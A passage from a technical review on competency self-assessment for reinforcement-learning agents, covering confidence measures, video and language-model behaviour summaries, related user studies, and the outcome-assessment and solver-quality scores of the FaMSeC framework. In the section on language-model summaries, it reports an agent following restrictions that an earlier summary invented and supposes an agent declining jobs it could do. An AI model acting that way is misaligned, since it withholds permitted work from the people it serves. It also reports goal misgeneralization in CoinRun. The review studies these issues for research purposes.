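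Training methods also affect Confidence. The Hopper agent learned with Soft Actor-Critic, which gives a policy a bonus for keeping its action probabilities spread out. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, strengthening this bonus initially spread the policy's choices over the entire range of actions. Training without such a bonus can have the opposite effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that rewarding a language model only for correct answers pushes it to put almost all its probability on one response. The model can then remain just as decisive when the input changes and the response is wrong.

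High Confidence can accompany skilled behaviour that fails at the task. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. They also found that the policy and the value network had learned different substitutes for the goal. They did not compute interestingness dimensions, but an agent like this could have high Confidence throughout and a rising Value as it approached an empty wall. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. To detect the problem in a trained agent, an analyst would have to compare its runs with the intended goal, as the contradictory-goals check did in Frogger.

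In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether an agent can tell when it needs help. They compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, including some based on the entropy of the action probabilities. The agents had mastered their training tasks and then faced unfamiliar ones in 19 simulated environments. No method was consistently the best, and all fell well short of the best possible decisions. A threshold on Confidence may work for a particular agent and task, but the agent's designers would have to confirm this by comparing Confidence with actual failures.

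Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 study had human participants, so they do not show whether the numbers help people judge an agent correctly. Sequeira and Gervasio call their experiments a necessary first step and aim the toolkit at designers who are experts in reinforcement learning. They had tested the earlier, counter-based version with people, who judged the Frogger agents from short video summaries.

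## Summarising past behaviour for people, and what viewers learn from it

A behaviour summary is a short selection or description of an agent's past behaviour that lets a person judge the agent without watching every run. Most summaries are videos. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes their usual purpose as showing a user a few informative sequences that together give an overview of the policy's strengths or weaknesses. In user studies, well-chosen clips have helped people compare agents, but other selections have misled viewers about what an agent can do. A competency report that draws on such clips would have the same problem.

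### How software builds a video summary

The software runs the trained agent many times and scores each moment. It keeps the highest-scoring moments that fit within a time limit, adds some steps around each one for context, and tries to avoid clips that look alike. The score matters most. If the hospital robot makes 50 runs of 200 steps each, five clips of 40 steps show only 2% of what it did.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score a state by how much the choice of action matters there:

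I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. In an empty corridor, the robot might estimate 6 for driving forward and 5 for turning or waiting, so the importance is 1. If a patient steps in front of it, driving forward might be worth −20 and waiting 5, so the importance is 25.

The algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, selects clips while the simulations are running. It fills the summary with the first clips it finds, then replaces the clip of the least important state whenever it finds a more important one. After taking a clip, it ignores the next 50 steps so that clips do not overlap. In their experiments, Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations and kept five clips of 40 steps each, including ten steps after the important state.

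The most important states may all be alike. Suppose a summary holds three near-collisions with importance scores of 21, 20 and 19, and a difficult lift door with a score of 12. If a new near-collision scores 20.5, HIGHLIGHTS drops the lift door because it has the lowest score. The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new state only with the most similar one in the summary. If that is the near-collision scored 20, the new clip replaces it because it scores higher, and the lift door stays.

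Sequeira and Gervasio used another diversity rule in their Frogger study. When there was one clip too many, their software kept the set with the highest product of the largest and smallest distances between any two clips. Distance was the difference in game score. On a scale from 0 to 1, clips at 0, 0.1 and 1 have a product of 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, while clips at 0, 0.5 and 1 have a product of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the software would keep the evenly spaced set. Sequeira and Gervasio also faded each clip in and out, because viewers could not always tell which moment they were supposed to notice.

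Importance depends on the agent's own estimates, so a poorly trained agent may give a low score to a state that people would consider important. If the robot gives all four actions similar values in front of the new glass door, the moment scores close to zero and viewers never see it. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness and suggest combining the estimates of several agents.

### Choosing the better of two agents

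Amir and Amir tested their summaries on three agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, in which players eat pellets in a maze while ghosts chase them. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the score hidden, and chose which agent they wanted to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

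The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS with random clips and with clips from the start of the agent's play. The odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. For example, if 60% of people chose correctly with random clips, about 78% would do so with HIGHLIGHTS. The opening clips were particularly misleading when the agents differed most. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers saw the best agent take risks early and expected it to lose.

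The second experiment, with 48 participants, tested the diverse variant. In the hardest comparison, between the agents with 200 and 400 games of training, this variant raised the odds of a correct choice by a factor of 4.2 over plain HIGHLIGHTS. It made no significant difference in the two easier comparisons. Many participants in the hardest comparison said they based their choice on a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent. The clip led them to the right answer, but ghosts also catch better agents, and one clip does not show how often each agent is caught. Amir and Amir therefore want summaries to convey how likely each situation is.

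Viewers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the second experiment, participants chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir think viewers may find a short summary sufficient because they do not know what it leaves out.

These experiments tested whether people could pick the better agent, which is easier than judging whether one agent is good enough for a job. A person could correctly prefer the 2,000-game agent without knowing whether it scores 2,000 points or 4,000. HIGHLIGHTS can also fail at comparisons. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that different agents often find the same states important, such as those near a goal or danger. If the agents act alike in those states, their summaries may look alike even when their overall abilities differ greatly. Its method instead selects moments where the agents would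 act differently. This helps a user choose between two agents, but a ward nurse usually has one robot and needs to know whether to send it.

### Critical states and the decision to take control

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, studied a decision closer to the nurse's. They asked whether clips could help people decide if they should use a policy at all and when they should take control from it. They call a state critical if it is very important to take a certain action there, and they give two ways to find such states. One selects states where the entropy of the policy's action probabilities is below a threshold. The other selects states where

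maxₐ Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over all actions

is above a threshold. They found the version with action values more reliable, because a policy may learn to raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment.

Subtracting the average action value from the highest can rank states differently from subtracting the minimum, which is what HIGHLIGHTS does. Suppose four actions have values of 10, 9, 9 and −20 in one state and 10, −20, −20 and −20 in another. HIGHLIGHTS gives both states an importance of 30. With the average, the scores are 8 and 22.5, so the state with only one safe action ranks much higher. This partly addresses Amir and Amir's concern that, under their own measure, a single terrible action can make a state look important even though the agent would never choose it.

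Huang and colleagues intend users to compare the policy's critical states with the states that users themselves consider critical. Suppose a self-driving car's critical states include some with a pedestrian on a crosswalk but none with a pedestrian elsewhere on the road. The user might still accept the car, but would know to take over when somebody crosses outside a crosswalk.

Their first study tested whether people notice such problems in the game Pong. The researchers divided 72 participants into six groups and constructed the critical states by hand, so that each set had at most one kind of error. One group saw a correct set, and another saw a set that lacked an important state. Two groups saw sets that included a state where the action mattered little or not at all, and one saw a set in which the policy chose the wrong action. The last group saw no states and was told only that the policy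 won 95% of the time.

Seeing a wrong action sharply lowered participants' trust and their willingness to use the policy. A missing critical state did not significantly lower either, although people in that group tended to take control somewhat more often. A missing state is harder to notice because viewers must infer what the policy has overlooked from pictures that do not show it. Almost half of the participants who saw a correct set also took control unnecessarily in a critical situation, even though they had watched the policy handle similar ones.

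The second study used two trained driving policies and 60 participants. The better policy crashed about once every 700 steps. The worse one crashed about once every 640 and also failed in a few simple traffic situations. Some participants saw critical states, which the software selected by recording 10,000 steps of each policy, grouping the most critical 10% into ten clusters and picking the most critical state from each. Others saw random states or a one-minute drive.

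People who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one, while the other two groups showed no significant difference. The critical-states group also gave the better policy higher trust ratings, but not significantly so. They were less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues interpret this as greater trust and welcome it, but they defined appropriate trust as preferring the better policy, so the study does not show how much trust either policy deserved.

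### The Frogger study

Sequeira and Gervasio asked whether viewers could recognise what each agent was good and bad at. In their version of Frogger, two frogs must reach lilypads to complete a level. The player has three lives and loses one if a frog is hit by a car or falls into the river, or if the level's 100 moves run out. The researchers used the same three agents as in their analysis of interestingness elements and tested each in 2,000 games after training.

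| Agent | Design | Average level | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost to the move limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | Sees cars at a moderate distance | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | Sees cars from far away, which makes it overcautious | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | Received a huge penalty for dying in the river | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

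They then made 11 types of video summary from the interestingness elements. Six types each had four clips of a single kind: value maxima, value minima, states where the agent's actions were certain, states where they were uncertain, states it visited often, or states it visited rarely. Three types combined opposite kinds, with two clips of each. One type had one clip of each of the six kinds. The last type was a continuous sequence of up to 80 steps from a value minimum to a value maximum. All other clips lasted 21 steps, or about five seconds.

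The researchers recruited 82 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They excluded five who answered at most two of five quiz questions about the game correctly or spent less than six minutes on the survey, which left 77. Each participant saw six randomly selected summary types, and for each type watched all three agents side by side. The researchers wanted participants to believe the agents were human, so the instructions called them "players".

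For each agent, participants marked the regions of the game where it spent most of its time and those where it needed more practice. They also rated whether it could reach advanced levels, whether it needed help, and how confident they were in their answers.

Sequeira and Gervasio checked these judgements against the agents' records from the 2,000 games. They turned the answers about practice into a probability distribution over the game's four regions and did the same with the agent's deaths in each region. They then calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. To check whether people saw how the three agents differed, they used the same measure to compare the ratings for advanced levels with the levels reached, and the ratings for help with the lives lost. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

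| Summary type | Practice: optimised | Practice: high-vision | Practice: fear-water | Comparing levels | Comparing need for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
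| Maxima and minima | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each kind | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Sequence | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Clips of only good or only bad moments misled people. Viewers who saw only minima tended to think all the agents failed about equally, and they underestimated the optimised agent. Those who saw only maxima, or only states in which the agent was certain, could better tell which agent needed help but misjudged where the high-vision agent needed practice. Clips of frequent situations gave viewers an almost perfect picture of the levels the agents reached, but the worst picture of how much help they needed.

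The mixture of frequent and infrequent situations worked well overall, with scores at or near the best for practice with all three agents and good results on both comparisons. Sequeira and Gervasio explain that frequent situations show where an agent spends its time, while infrequent ones can help show when it fails. The mixture was less successful at showing where the high-vision and fear-water agents spent their time, with divergences of 0.30 and 0.50.

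Showing one clip of each kind gave viewers a poor idea of the levels the agents could reach. It also produced the lowest confidence, although confidence varied little between most summary types. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the variety confused people and that the many rare or uncertain moments made the agents look worse than they were. The single sequence produced the highest confidence and a fairly accurate comparison of the agents, so it is a good option when a user has time for only one clip.

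No summary revealed the fear-water agent's real weakness, its refusal to jump onto the logs. Viewers thought it needed practice everywhere. The divergence scores alone cannot show this failure, because they compare viewers' answers with where the agent died, and this agent never died in the river. A viewer who correctly said it needed practice there would have counted as wrong. The practice measure also excluded lives lost to the move limit, which made up 70% of the high-vision agent's losses.

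Another of the study's measures makes the fear-water result look worse than it may have been. The researchers compared ratings and performance for each agent separately using the Hellinger distance, which also runs from 0 to 1. The fear-water agent scored 0.98 or 0.99 with every summary. But it never got past level 1 and lost all three lives in every game, so its performance did not vary. Any normal disagreement among viewers would then push the distance close to 1, even if their average rating was right.

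### Summaries written by language models

Viewers of videos have to work out the pattern in an agent's behaviour themselves. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) have a language model describe it in text. Their system, SySLLM, uses fixed rules to turn each observation and action into a sentence, for example that the agent faces a locked door with a key to its left. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, then receives a log of these sentences and the rewards, a description of the task, and instructions for the summary. If the log is too long, the model summarises parts of it and then summarises those summaries.

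Because the model's answers vary, the system generates several candidate summaries and converts each into a vector that represents its meaning. It ranks them by distance from the average vector and picks the one in the middle of the ranking. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier version of the work, explains that candidates near the average tend to be too general and distant ones too specific. The procedure finds a typical summary but does not check it against the log, so an error that most candidates share is likely to appear in the chosen summary.

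To test accuracy, the researchers showed two-minute videos of the agents to six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning and asked them to write their own summaries. SySLLM covered 84% of the students' points, with half credit for partial matches. The students also judged the points that only SySLLM had made, and its overall precision was 84%. At that rate, a 12-point summary would lose about two points of credit, for example because two claims had no support or four were only partly right. All the students who judged one agent rejected the claim that it frequently checked for walls in its path.

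The researchers then compared SySLLM's text summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study with 192 participants. About three quarters preferred the text, and they rated it higher on all eight measures, including clarity and accuracy. But when they had to match a summary to one of three short videos of different agents, the text gave no significant advantage for any agent. For one agent, readers of the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

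*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested summaries of how teams of agents divide up tasks. Participants answered questions about the teams' coordination better with these summaries than with a set of separate flowcharts, but showed only a limited preference for them. A developer who relies on satisfaction ratings could therefore choose the less informative format.

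A language model that summarises behaviour in text can also state conclusions that the record does not support. The 2025 paper prints a full SySLLM summary of an agent that finds a key and unlocks a door. The summary gave the number of episodes analysed as 70, but the researchers had logged 50. The number may have come from the limit of 70 steps per episode in the model's instructions. The summary also described the agent's range of vision as limited and recommended expanding it. According to the paper, the agent could see every cell in the half of the grid in front of it. The prompt may have encouraged this mistake by asking the model to work out the agent's field of vision and suggesting that the agent might see only part of the grid.

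Other claims were too vague to be useful. SySLLM described a short-sighted version of the agent as finding keys and doors efficiently and using them correctly, yet that agent failed in 23% of 500 test episodes. The printed summary of the stronger agent gives no success rate, although the instructions listed it as an example of a figure to include. The expert evaluators would probably not catch such omissions, because two minutes of video are not enough to establish a success rate. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, so newer models may make fewer mistakes.

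Running a claim in a simulator can catch some errors. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that answers questions about what would happen if an agent followed a different policy. A language model writes that policy as code, and the system simulates it. The model sometimes wrote a policy that did not match the question, but adding a second model as a debugger significantly reduced both attempts and failures. This approach works for claims about behaviour that a program can reproduce, and less well for vague descriptions such as "efficient".

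Errors can also spread if an agent relies on its own summaries. Many language-model agents periodically summarise their work, discard most of the history and continue from the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studies summaries that contain a permission or requirement that contradicts the record. It cites an example from OpenAI in which an agent followed restrictions that its predecessor had invented. Similarly, an agent that reports its competency might decline jobs because an earlier summary wrongly listed them as beyond its abilities.

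Even an accurate summary may go unused. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026), researchers replaced agents' stored experience with empty or irrelevant text to test whether the agents used it. Performance fell sharply when they altered the raw records of past runs, but altering condensed summaries often had little effect. Giving an agent a summary of its past failures therefore does not guarantee that its report will reflect them.

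### From a summary to a self-report

A summary of past behaviour is evidence that viewers interpret, so two nurses could watch the same clips of the hospital robot and come to different conclusions about its reliability. If the robot instead reports a 90% chance of success, it makes a claim that they can check against its later deliveries.

Such a figure cannot come from the clips alone. Suppose, for example, that the robot succeeded in 340 of 350 runs on dry floors and 20 of 50 on wet ones, or 90% of its 400 runs overall. The software makes a summary from ten of these runs, and a viewer estimates the success rate by counting the successes.

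| How the software picks ten runs | Successes shown | Rate the viewer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted return | 10 | 100% |
| Largest gap between action values | 4 | 40% |
| Five common situations (dry) and five rare ones (wet) | 7 | 70% |
| At random | 9 on average | 90% on average |

The first two results are invented but plausible, because runs with a high predicted return usually go well, and the largest gaps between action values tend to occur near collisions. In the mixed selection, all five dry runs and two of the five wet ones succeed, which matches the true rates as closely as five runs of each can. Mixing common and rare situations worked well in Frogger, but here it makes the robot look much less reliable than it is. Random selection is right on average, but any one set of ten runs can mislead. All ten succeed in about a third of such sets, and two or more fail in about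 a quarter.

A report therefore needs success counts from the complete record, with the number of attempts, because "20 out of 50" is much stronger evidence than "two out of five". Counts can also reveal weaknesses that clips don't show. In 2,000 games, the fear-water agent never reached a lilypad and never died in the river, which together strongly suggest that it never enters the water. None of the 11 summaries made this clear to viewers.

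The software has to break the counts down by condition. An overall rate of 90% holds only while one run in eight takes place on a wet floor. If half of the next runs do, the expected rate falls to about 69%. An overall rate also doesn't help a user decide when to take control. The Pong participants who knew only that the policy won 95% of its games had this problem. Clips can help identify which conditions to count. If several failures in a summary happen on wet floors, the software can compare wet and dry runs in the full record.

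If the report includes clips, it should give the rule that selected them. A viewer who knows that the ten clips were chosen to include five dry and five wet runs will not read seven successes as a 70% success rate. If the viewer also knows that 350 of the 400 recorded runs were dry and 50 were wet, they can correct the estimate: 350/400 × 100% + 50/400 × 40% = 92.5%, which is close to the true 90%. This correction works only if the software picked the runs at random within each condition. If it picked the most dramatic wet runs, the clips show what can go wrong, but the viewer can't use them to estimate how often it does.

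Sequeira and Gervasio propose similar additions to their own videos, but did not test them. They would add figures for the agent's overall performance and short descriptions of what each clip illustrates. If a language model writes the text, ordinary software should calculate the counts and check every number, which would have caught the 70 episodes in the SySLLM summary. To test whether the report depends on the counts it was given, developers could also alter them and see whether the report changes, much as the study of stored experience replaced agents' memories.

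Finally, the report should warn about conditions that the record does not cover. Clips cannot provide this warning because they show only what has happened, and viewers may assume that the agent would do equally well elsewhere. An untested condition may be a combination of familiar ones. For example, the record may include many runs with the lift and 50 on wet floors, but none with both.

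## Forecasting success before a task begins

A record of past runs helps little with a task the agent has never tried, such as the hospital robot's first delivery to a new wing. Software can instead simulate the task many times before the robot sets off and compare the results with the user's competency standard. The resulting confidence score is called outcome assessment.

The simulation needs a starting situation, the agent's policy and a world model, which predicts the next situation from the current one and an action. The world model can be a simulator written by engineers or a neural network trained on earlier runs. In each simulated run, the policy picks an action, the world model draws one of the possible next situations according to their probabilities, and this repeats until the task ends. Each run yields a result, such as a return or an arrival time. Chance can affect every step,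 so runs from the same start can end differently, and the score summarises the results of all the runs.

### From simulated runs to a score

The user's standard enters the calculation as a threshold z*, the lowest acceptable result. Israelsen and colleagues calculate two averages over all the runs. The upper partial moment (UPM) is the average amount by which results exceed the threshold, with runs below it counting as zero. The lower partial moment (LPM) is the average shortfall, with runs above the threshold counting as zero. If z is the result of a run:

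UPM = average of max(z − z*, 0)

LPM = average of max(z* − z, 0)

The ratio UPM/LPM runs from zero to infinity, which makes it awkward to read. The paper therefore takes its logarithm and uses a logistic function to fit the result between −1 and 1:

score = 2 / (1 + e^(−log(UPM/LPM))) − 1 = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

The second form follows because e^(−log(UPM/LPM)) is simply LPM/UPM.

Suppose 70 of 100 simulated runs return +50, the other 30 return −100, and the threshold is 0. The UPM is 0.7 × 50 = 35 and the LPM is 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the score is 5/65, or 0.08. The agent meets the threshold in 70% of runs, but its score is close to zero because each failure falls short by twice as much as each success exceeds it.

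Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, turned the score into words for people supervising a simulated robot. The labels were "very bad" for scores below −0.75, "bad" from −0.75 to −0.25, "fair" from −0.25 to 0.25, "good" from 0.25 to 0.75 and "very good" above 0.75. "Good" starts at a gain-to-loss ratio of 5/3, and "very good" at a ratio of 7. Every row in the table has a success rate of 70%.

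| Successful runs | Failed runs | Threshold | UPM | LPM | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +50 | −100 | 0 | 35 | 30 | 0.08 | Fair |
| +50 | −20 | 0 | 35 | 6 | 0.71 | Good |
| +50 | −200 | 0 | 35 | 60 | −0.26 | Bad |
| +50 | −100 | 40 | 7 | 42 | −0.71 | Bad |

"Fair" means that average gains and average losses roughly balance. Conlon and colleagues describe it as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of the user's expectations, but the first row is a counterexample, with chances of 70% and 30%.

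If only success or failure matters, software can count the runs on each side of the threshold and ignore how far each run falls from it. Israelsen and colleagues recommend this version, which uses the Omega ratio, for tasks with two possible outcomes. This gives a score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in all four rows.

### A formula that cannot give a bad score

The formula printed by Conlon and colleagues differs from the one above. It adds up the returns themselves, weighted by their probabilities, where the long paper adds up their distances from the threshold. It also leaves out the logarithm:

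score = 2 / (1 + e^(A/B)) − 1

A is the weighted sum of returns above the threshold, and B is the weighted sum of those below it. Their study set the threshold at 0, so A was never negative and B was never positive. A/B was therefore at most 0 and e^(A/B) at most 1, which kept the score from falling below 0. For a robot whose return is −100 in every run, A is 0 and the score is 0, or "fair", whereas the long paper's formula gives it −1.

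The mistake may affect only the printed formula and not the study's software. Anyone who implements the score should use the long paper's version.

### What the score leaves out

Israelsen and colleagues use partial moments for this purpose, as financial analysts do to compare investments. They do not use the value function, partly because it is only an average. They also considered cumulative prospect theory, psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes, which holds that people give losses more weight than equal gains and overweight extreme outcomes. They decided against it because it would require a separate set of weights for each user.

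UPM − LPM equals the average result minus the threshold, so whether the score is positive or negative depends only on whether the average is above or below the threshold. The spread affects only how far the score is from zero.

Very different agents can also get similar scores, as Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one agent returns +10 in 99% of runs and −300 in the rest, while another returns +300 in 10% of runs and −10 in the rest. With a threshold of 0, the first scores 0.53 and the second 0.54, so both are labeled "good", although the first succeeds almost every time and the second usually fails. An agent that returns +1 in every run scores a perfect 1 because it has no losses. Its label, "very good", is misleading because it is described as meaning that the robot will greatly exceed expectations.

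The precision of the score also depends on the number of simulations. Conlon and colleagues ran 100 for each task. If 70 succeed, the simulator's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 78%. In the first example, those rates correspond to scores of −0.14 and 0.28, so another 100 runs could change the label from "fair" to "good". Running 10,000 simulations would reduce this uncertainty to about one percentage point either way, but would take 100 times as much computation.

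### Five factors in an agent's confidence

An outcome score may be low because the task is hard, the agent planned badly, or its model of the world is wrong. Israelsen and colleagues' framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), separates these causes into five factors. The last column lists changes that should lower each factor in their example of the doughnut truck and the motorcycle gang.

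| Factor | Question | What should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Will the results be good enough? | A compulsory stop far from the goal |
| Solver quality | Has the agent found a good enough policy? | Less computation for planning |
| Model and data quality | Does the agent's model match the real world? | A coarser model of the truck's movements |
| Alignment with user intent | Does the agent's formal task match what the user wants? | Unclear instructions from the dispatcher |
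| Past experience | How have this agent and similar ones done before? | Poor results on the same roads |

*Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of an athlete to explain the difference between the first two factors. A capable athlete whose team is far behind has high solver quality and a low outcome score. A weak and naive athlete may expect to win, but that forecast is untrustworthy.

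The original method for outcome assessment assumed that the other four factors were perfect, so the outcome score may be misleading if the policy is poor or the model is wrong. A low outcome score, however, is no reason to doubt the assessment of the policy. Israelsen and colleagues suggest reporting either all five factors side by side or only the worst.

### How software measures solver quality

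A solver is the algorithm that works out a policy from the agent's model of the task. Israelsen and colleagues test a solver by comparing it with a trusted one, which may use far more time and computing power than the agent has. Ideally, the test would compare the solver's policy with the best possible one, but finding that policy is usually impractical for a large task.

Running the trusted solver on each new task would defeat the purpose. The researchers therefore run it in advance on many training tasks and record the returns. They then train a surrogate model, which predicts the average and spread of the trusted solver's returns from features of the task, such as the number of road junctions. For a new task, the software simulates only the agent's own solver and compares its returns with this prediction:

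q = ±√(|μ_C − μ_T| / (r_H − r_L)) × H

score = 2 / (1 + e^(−5q))

μ_C and μ_T are the average returns of the agent's solver and the trusted one, and q is positive if the agent's solver has the higher average. H is the Hellinger distance between the two sets of returns, which is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. r_H and r_L are the highest and lowest returns in the training tasks. The score is 1 if the solvers are equally good, approaches 0 if the agent's solver is much worse and approaches 2 if it is much better.

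The score takes the range of returns into account so that trivial differences do not look important. Suppose the trusted solver averages 1 and the agent's solver averages 2, both with almost no variation. The distributions do not overlap, so H is 1. The score is only 1.06 if returns in the training tasks run from −1,000 to 1,000, but 1.66 if they cover a range of 10.

The formula above corrects two apparent misprints. The long paper subtracts the averages in the wrong order, which would give a better solver a lower score. The 2018 paper has the right order. Both papers divide q by 5 instead of multiplying it by 5, but they also state that the score levels off near q = ±1. Multiplying gives a score of 1.99 at q = 1, which fits that description, while dividing gives only 1.10.

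If two solvers have the same average return, the corrected formula still gives a q of 0 and a score of 1, however widely their returns vary. A solver that always returns 5 therefore gets the same rating as one that returns 105 or −95 with equal probability.

### The delivery-truck simulations

To test outcome assessment, Israelsen and colleagues gave the truck the best possible policy for its model. The truck gained 1,000 points for reaching the goal, lost 1,000 if the gang caught it, and lost 100 for every step on the road. With the threshold at 0, it had to arrive within about ten steps without being caught. In 10,000 simulated runs on one road network, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than it arrived, so the score was negative. Because no better policy existed, the low score reflected the difficulty of the task.

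They then ran 1,000 simulations on each of three other networks. On the first, the truck could not reach the goal without meeting the gang, and the score showed no chance of success. The second had a few ways through, and its score was higher but still low. The third had several escape routes and scored much higher. When the researchers replaced the policy on the third network with one from a solver that had stopped too early, every return was negative and the score fell to −1. A user who saw only that score could wrongly conclude that the road network was the problem, when the cause was poor planning.

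The tests of solver quality used Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating possible sequences of moves. Its search depth is the number of moves it looks ahead. On a network with 13 junctions, solvers with depths of 6 to 10 were about as good as the trusted solver, which had a depth of 9, while those with depths of 1 to 3 were much worse.

On a network with 45 junctions, the trusted solver had a depth of 25, and only depths of 22 and 28 matched it. Depths of 7 and 10, which had been good enough on the smaller network, performed very badly. A depth of 1 scored 0.83, better than every tested depth from 4 to 19. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that solvers at these middling depths planned far enough ahead to make the truck hesitate, but not far enough to find a way out, so it lost points by loitering. More planning therefore does not always make the agent more competent.

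These two experiments compared the solvers directly. Two more used a surrogate model trained on 341 randomly generated road networks, with a trusted solver of depth 8. One varied the chance that the truck makes its intended move. At 75%, a solver of depth 3 was slightly worse than the trusted one and a solver of depth 1 was much worse. At 25%, the depth-3 solver was slightly better. The trusted solver may have been a poor standard for comparison there, or the surrogate may have underestimated it, and the score alone doesn't show which. The surrogate also summarises returns by their average and spread, although the truck's returns form two separate clusters, one for arrivals and one for captures.

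### Why three factors have no detailed method

*Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey by Israelsen and Ahmed, reported that only two of the five factors, outcome assessment and solver quality, had been worked out quantitatively. The long paper still has detailed implementations of only these two. Both take the agent's model as given and use numbers the software can produce by simulation. The other three factors concern whether somebody described the task properly, which depends on the judgement of designers and users.

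Assessing model quality comes closest to a practical method. If the agent has a log of real runs, software can test how likely its model was to produce them. This does not help before the first delivery on a new road network, when no log exists. The test is also difficult when the model is only available as a simulator or a neural network, which may not give explicit probabilities for each possible next situation.

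Alignment has two parts, correctness and coverage. Correctness is whether the agent's preferences match the user's. To measure this, researchers could adapt methods that infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Coverage is whether the model includes everything that matters to the user, and Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can measure it. For example, a hospital robot's model could leave out people in the corridor and still score perfectly on every outcome it includes.

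Past experience could add information that the model lacks. In the truck example, high fuel prices might lead the gang to give up chases early or to wait in ambush at places that are hard to escape. Another company's trucks may already have encountered these tactics, but the researchers have no general formula for weighting that evidence.

### Scoring several outcomes at once

A return often combines things that a user would prefer to consider separately. Generalized Outcome Assessment lets the user sort results into categories and rank them from worst to best. The user then chooses the lowest acceptable category. Categories at or above it contribute to the UPM, with one point for that category, two for the next one up, and so on. Those below it contribute to the LPM in the same way.

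Suppose simulations give the hospital robot a 5% chance of a collision, a 10% chance of failing to deliver, a 25% chance of arriving late and a 60% chance of arriving on time. If late deliveries are acceptable, the UPM is 0.25 × 1 + 0.60 × 2 = 1.45 and the LPM is 0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.20. The score is 0.76, or "very good". If only punctual deliveries are acceptable, the UPM and LPM are both 0.60, and the score is 0, or "fair".

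The categories are easier to understand than a return, but the method treats adjacent categories as equally far apart, so here a collision is only one point worse than a missed delivery. The user can change this by adding categories, but then the score depends partly on how finely the user divides the outcomes.

*Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) applied both kinds of outcome score to a simulated unmanned aircraft. According to Draper, the aircraft had to collect data from a radio tower while avoiding detection, and its assessment accounted for battery life and environmental conditions. The aircraft used a neural network as its world model, so the forecasts depended on both what the network had learned and the aircraft's planning.

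### Learning a world model from data

Engineers can write a simulator for a small road network, but many real tasks are too complicated to simulate by hand. For these, a learned world model must predict a range of possible futures and stay accurate over a whole task. In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) built one with a recurrent variational autoencoder, a neural network that turns random numbers into varied predictions and keeps a memory of earlier steps in the run.

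The researchers trained the model on runs in which the agent acted at random, so that they could later use it with any policy. To make a forecast, the software gives the model one real observation, the starting state. A planner chooses an action, the model predicts the next state, and the planner chooses again from there. The software does not use further observations to correct the forecast. Repeating the process produces a set of complete predicted runs, in which the software can count any outcome that interests the user.

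They tested the model on CartPole, in which a cart must balance a pole, and Pusher, in which a jointed arm must push a ball to a target. They compared it with two alternatives. One had no memory and drew each next state from a bell curve, while the other had memory but predicted only one future. The table gives Brier scores, for which lower is better.

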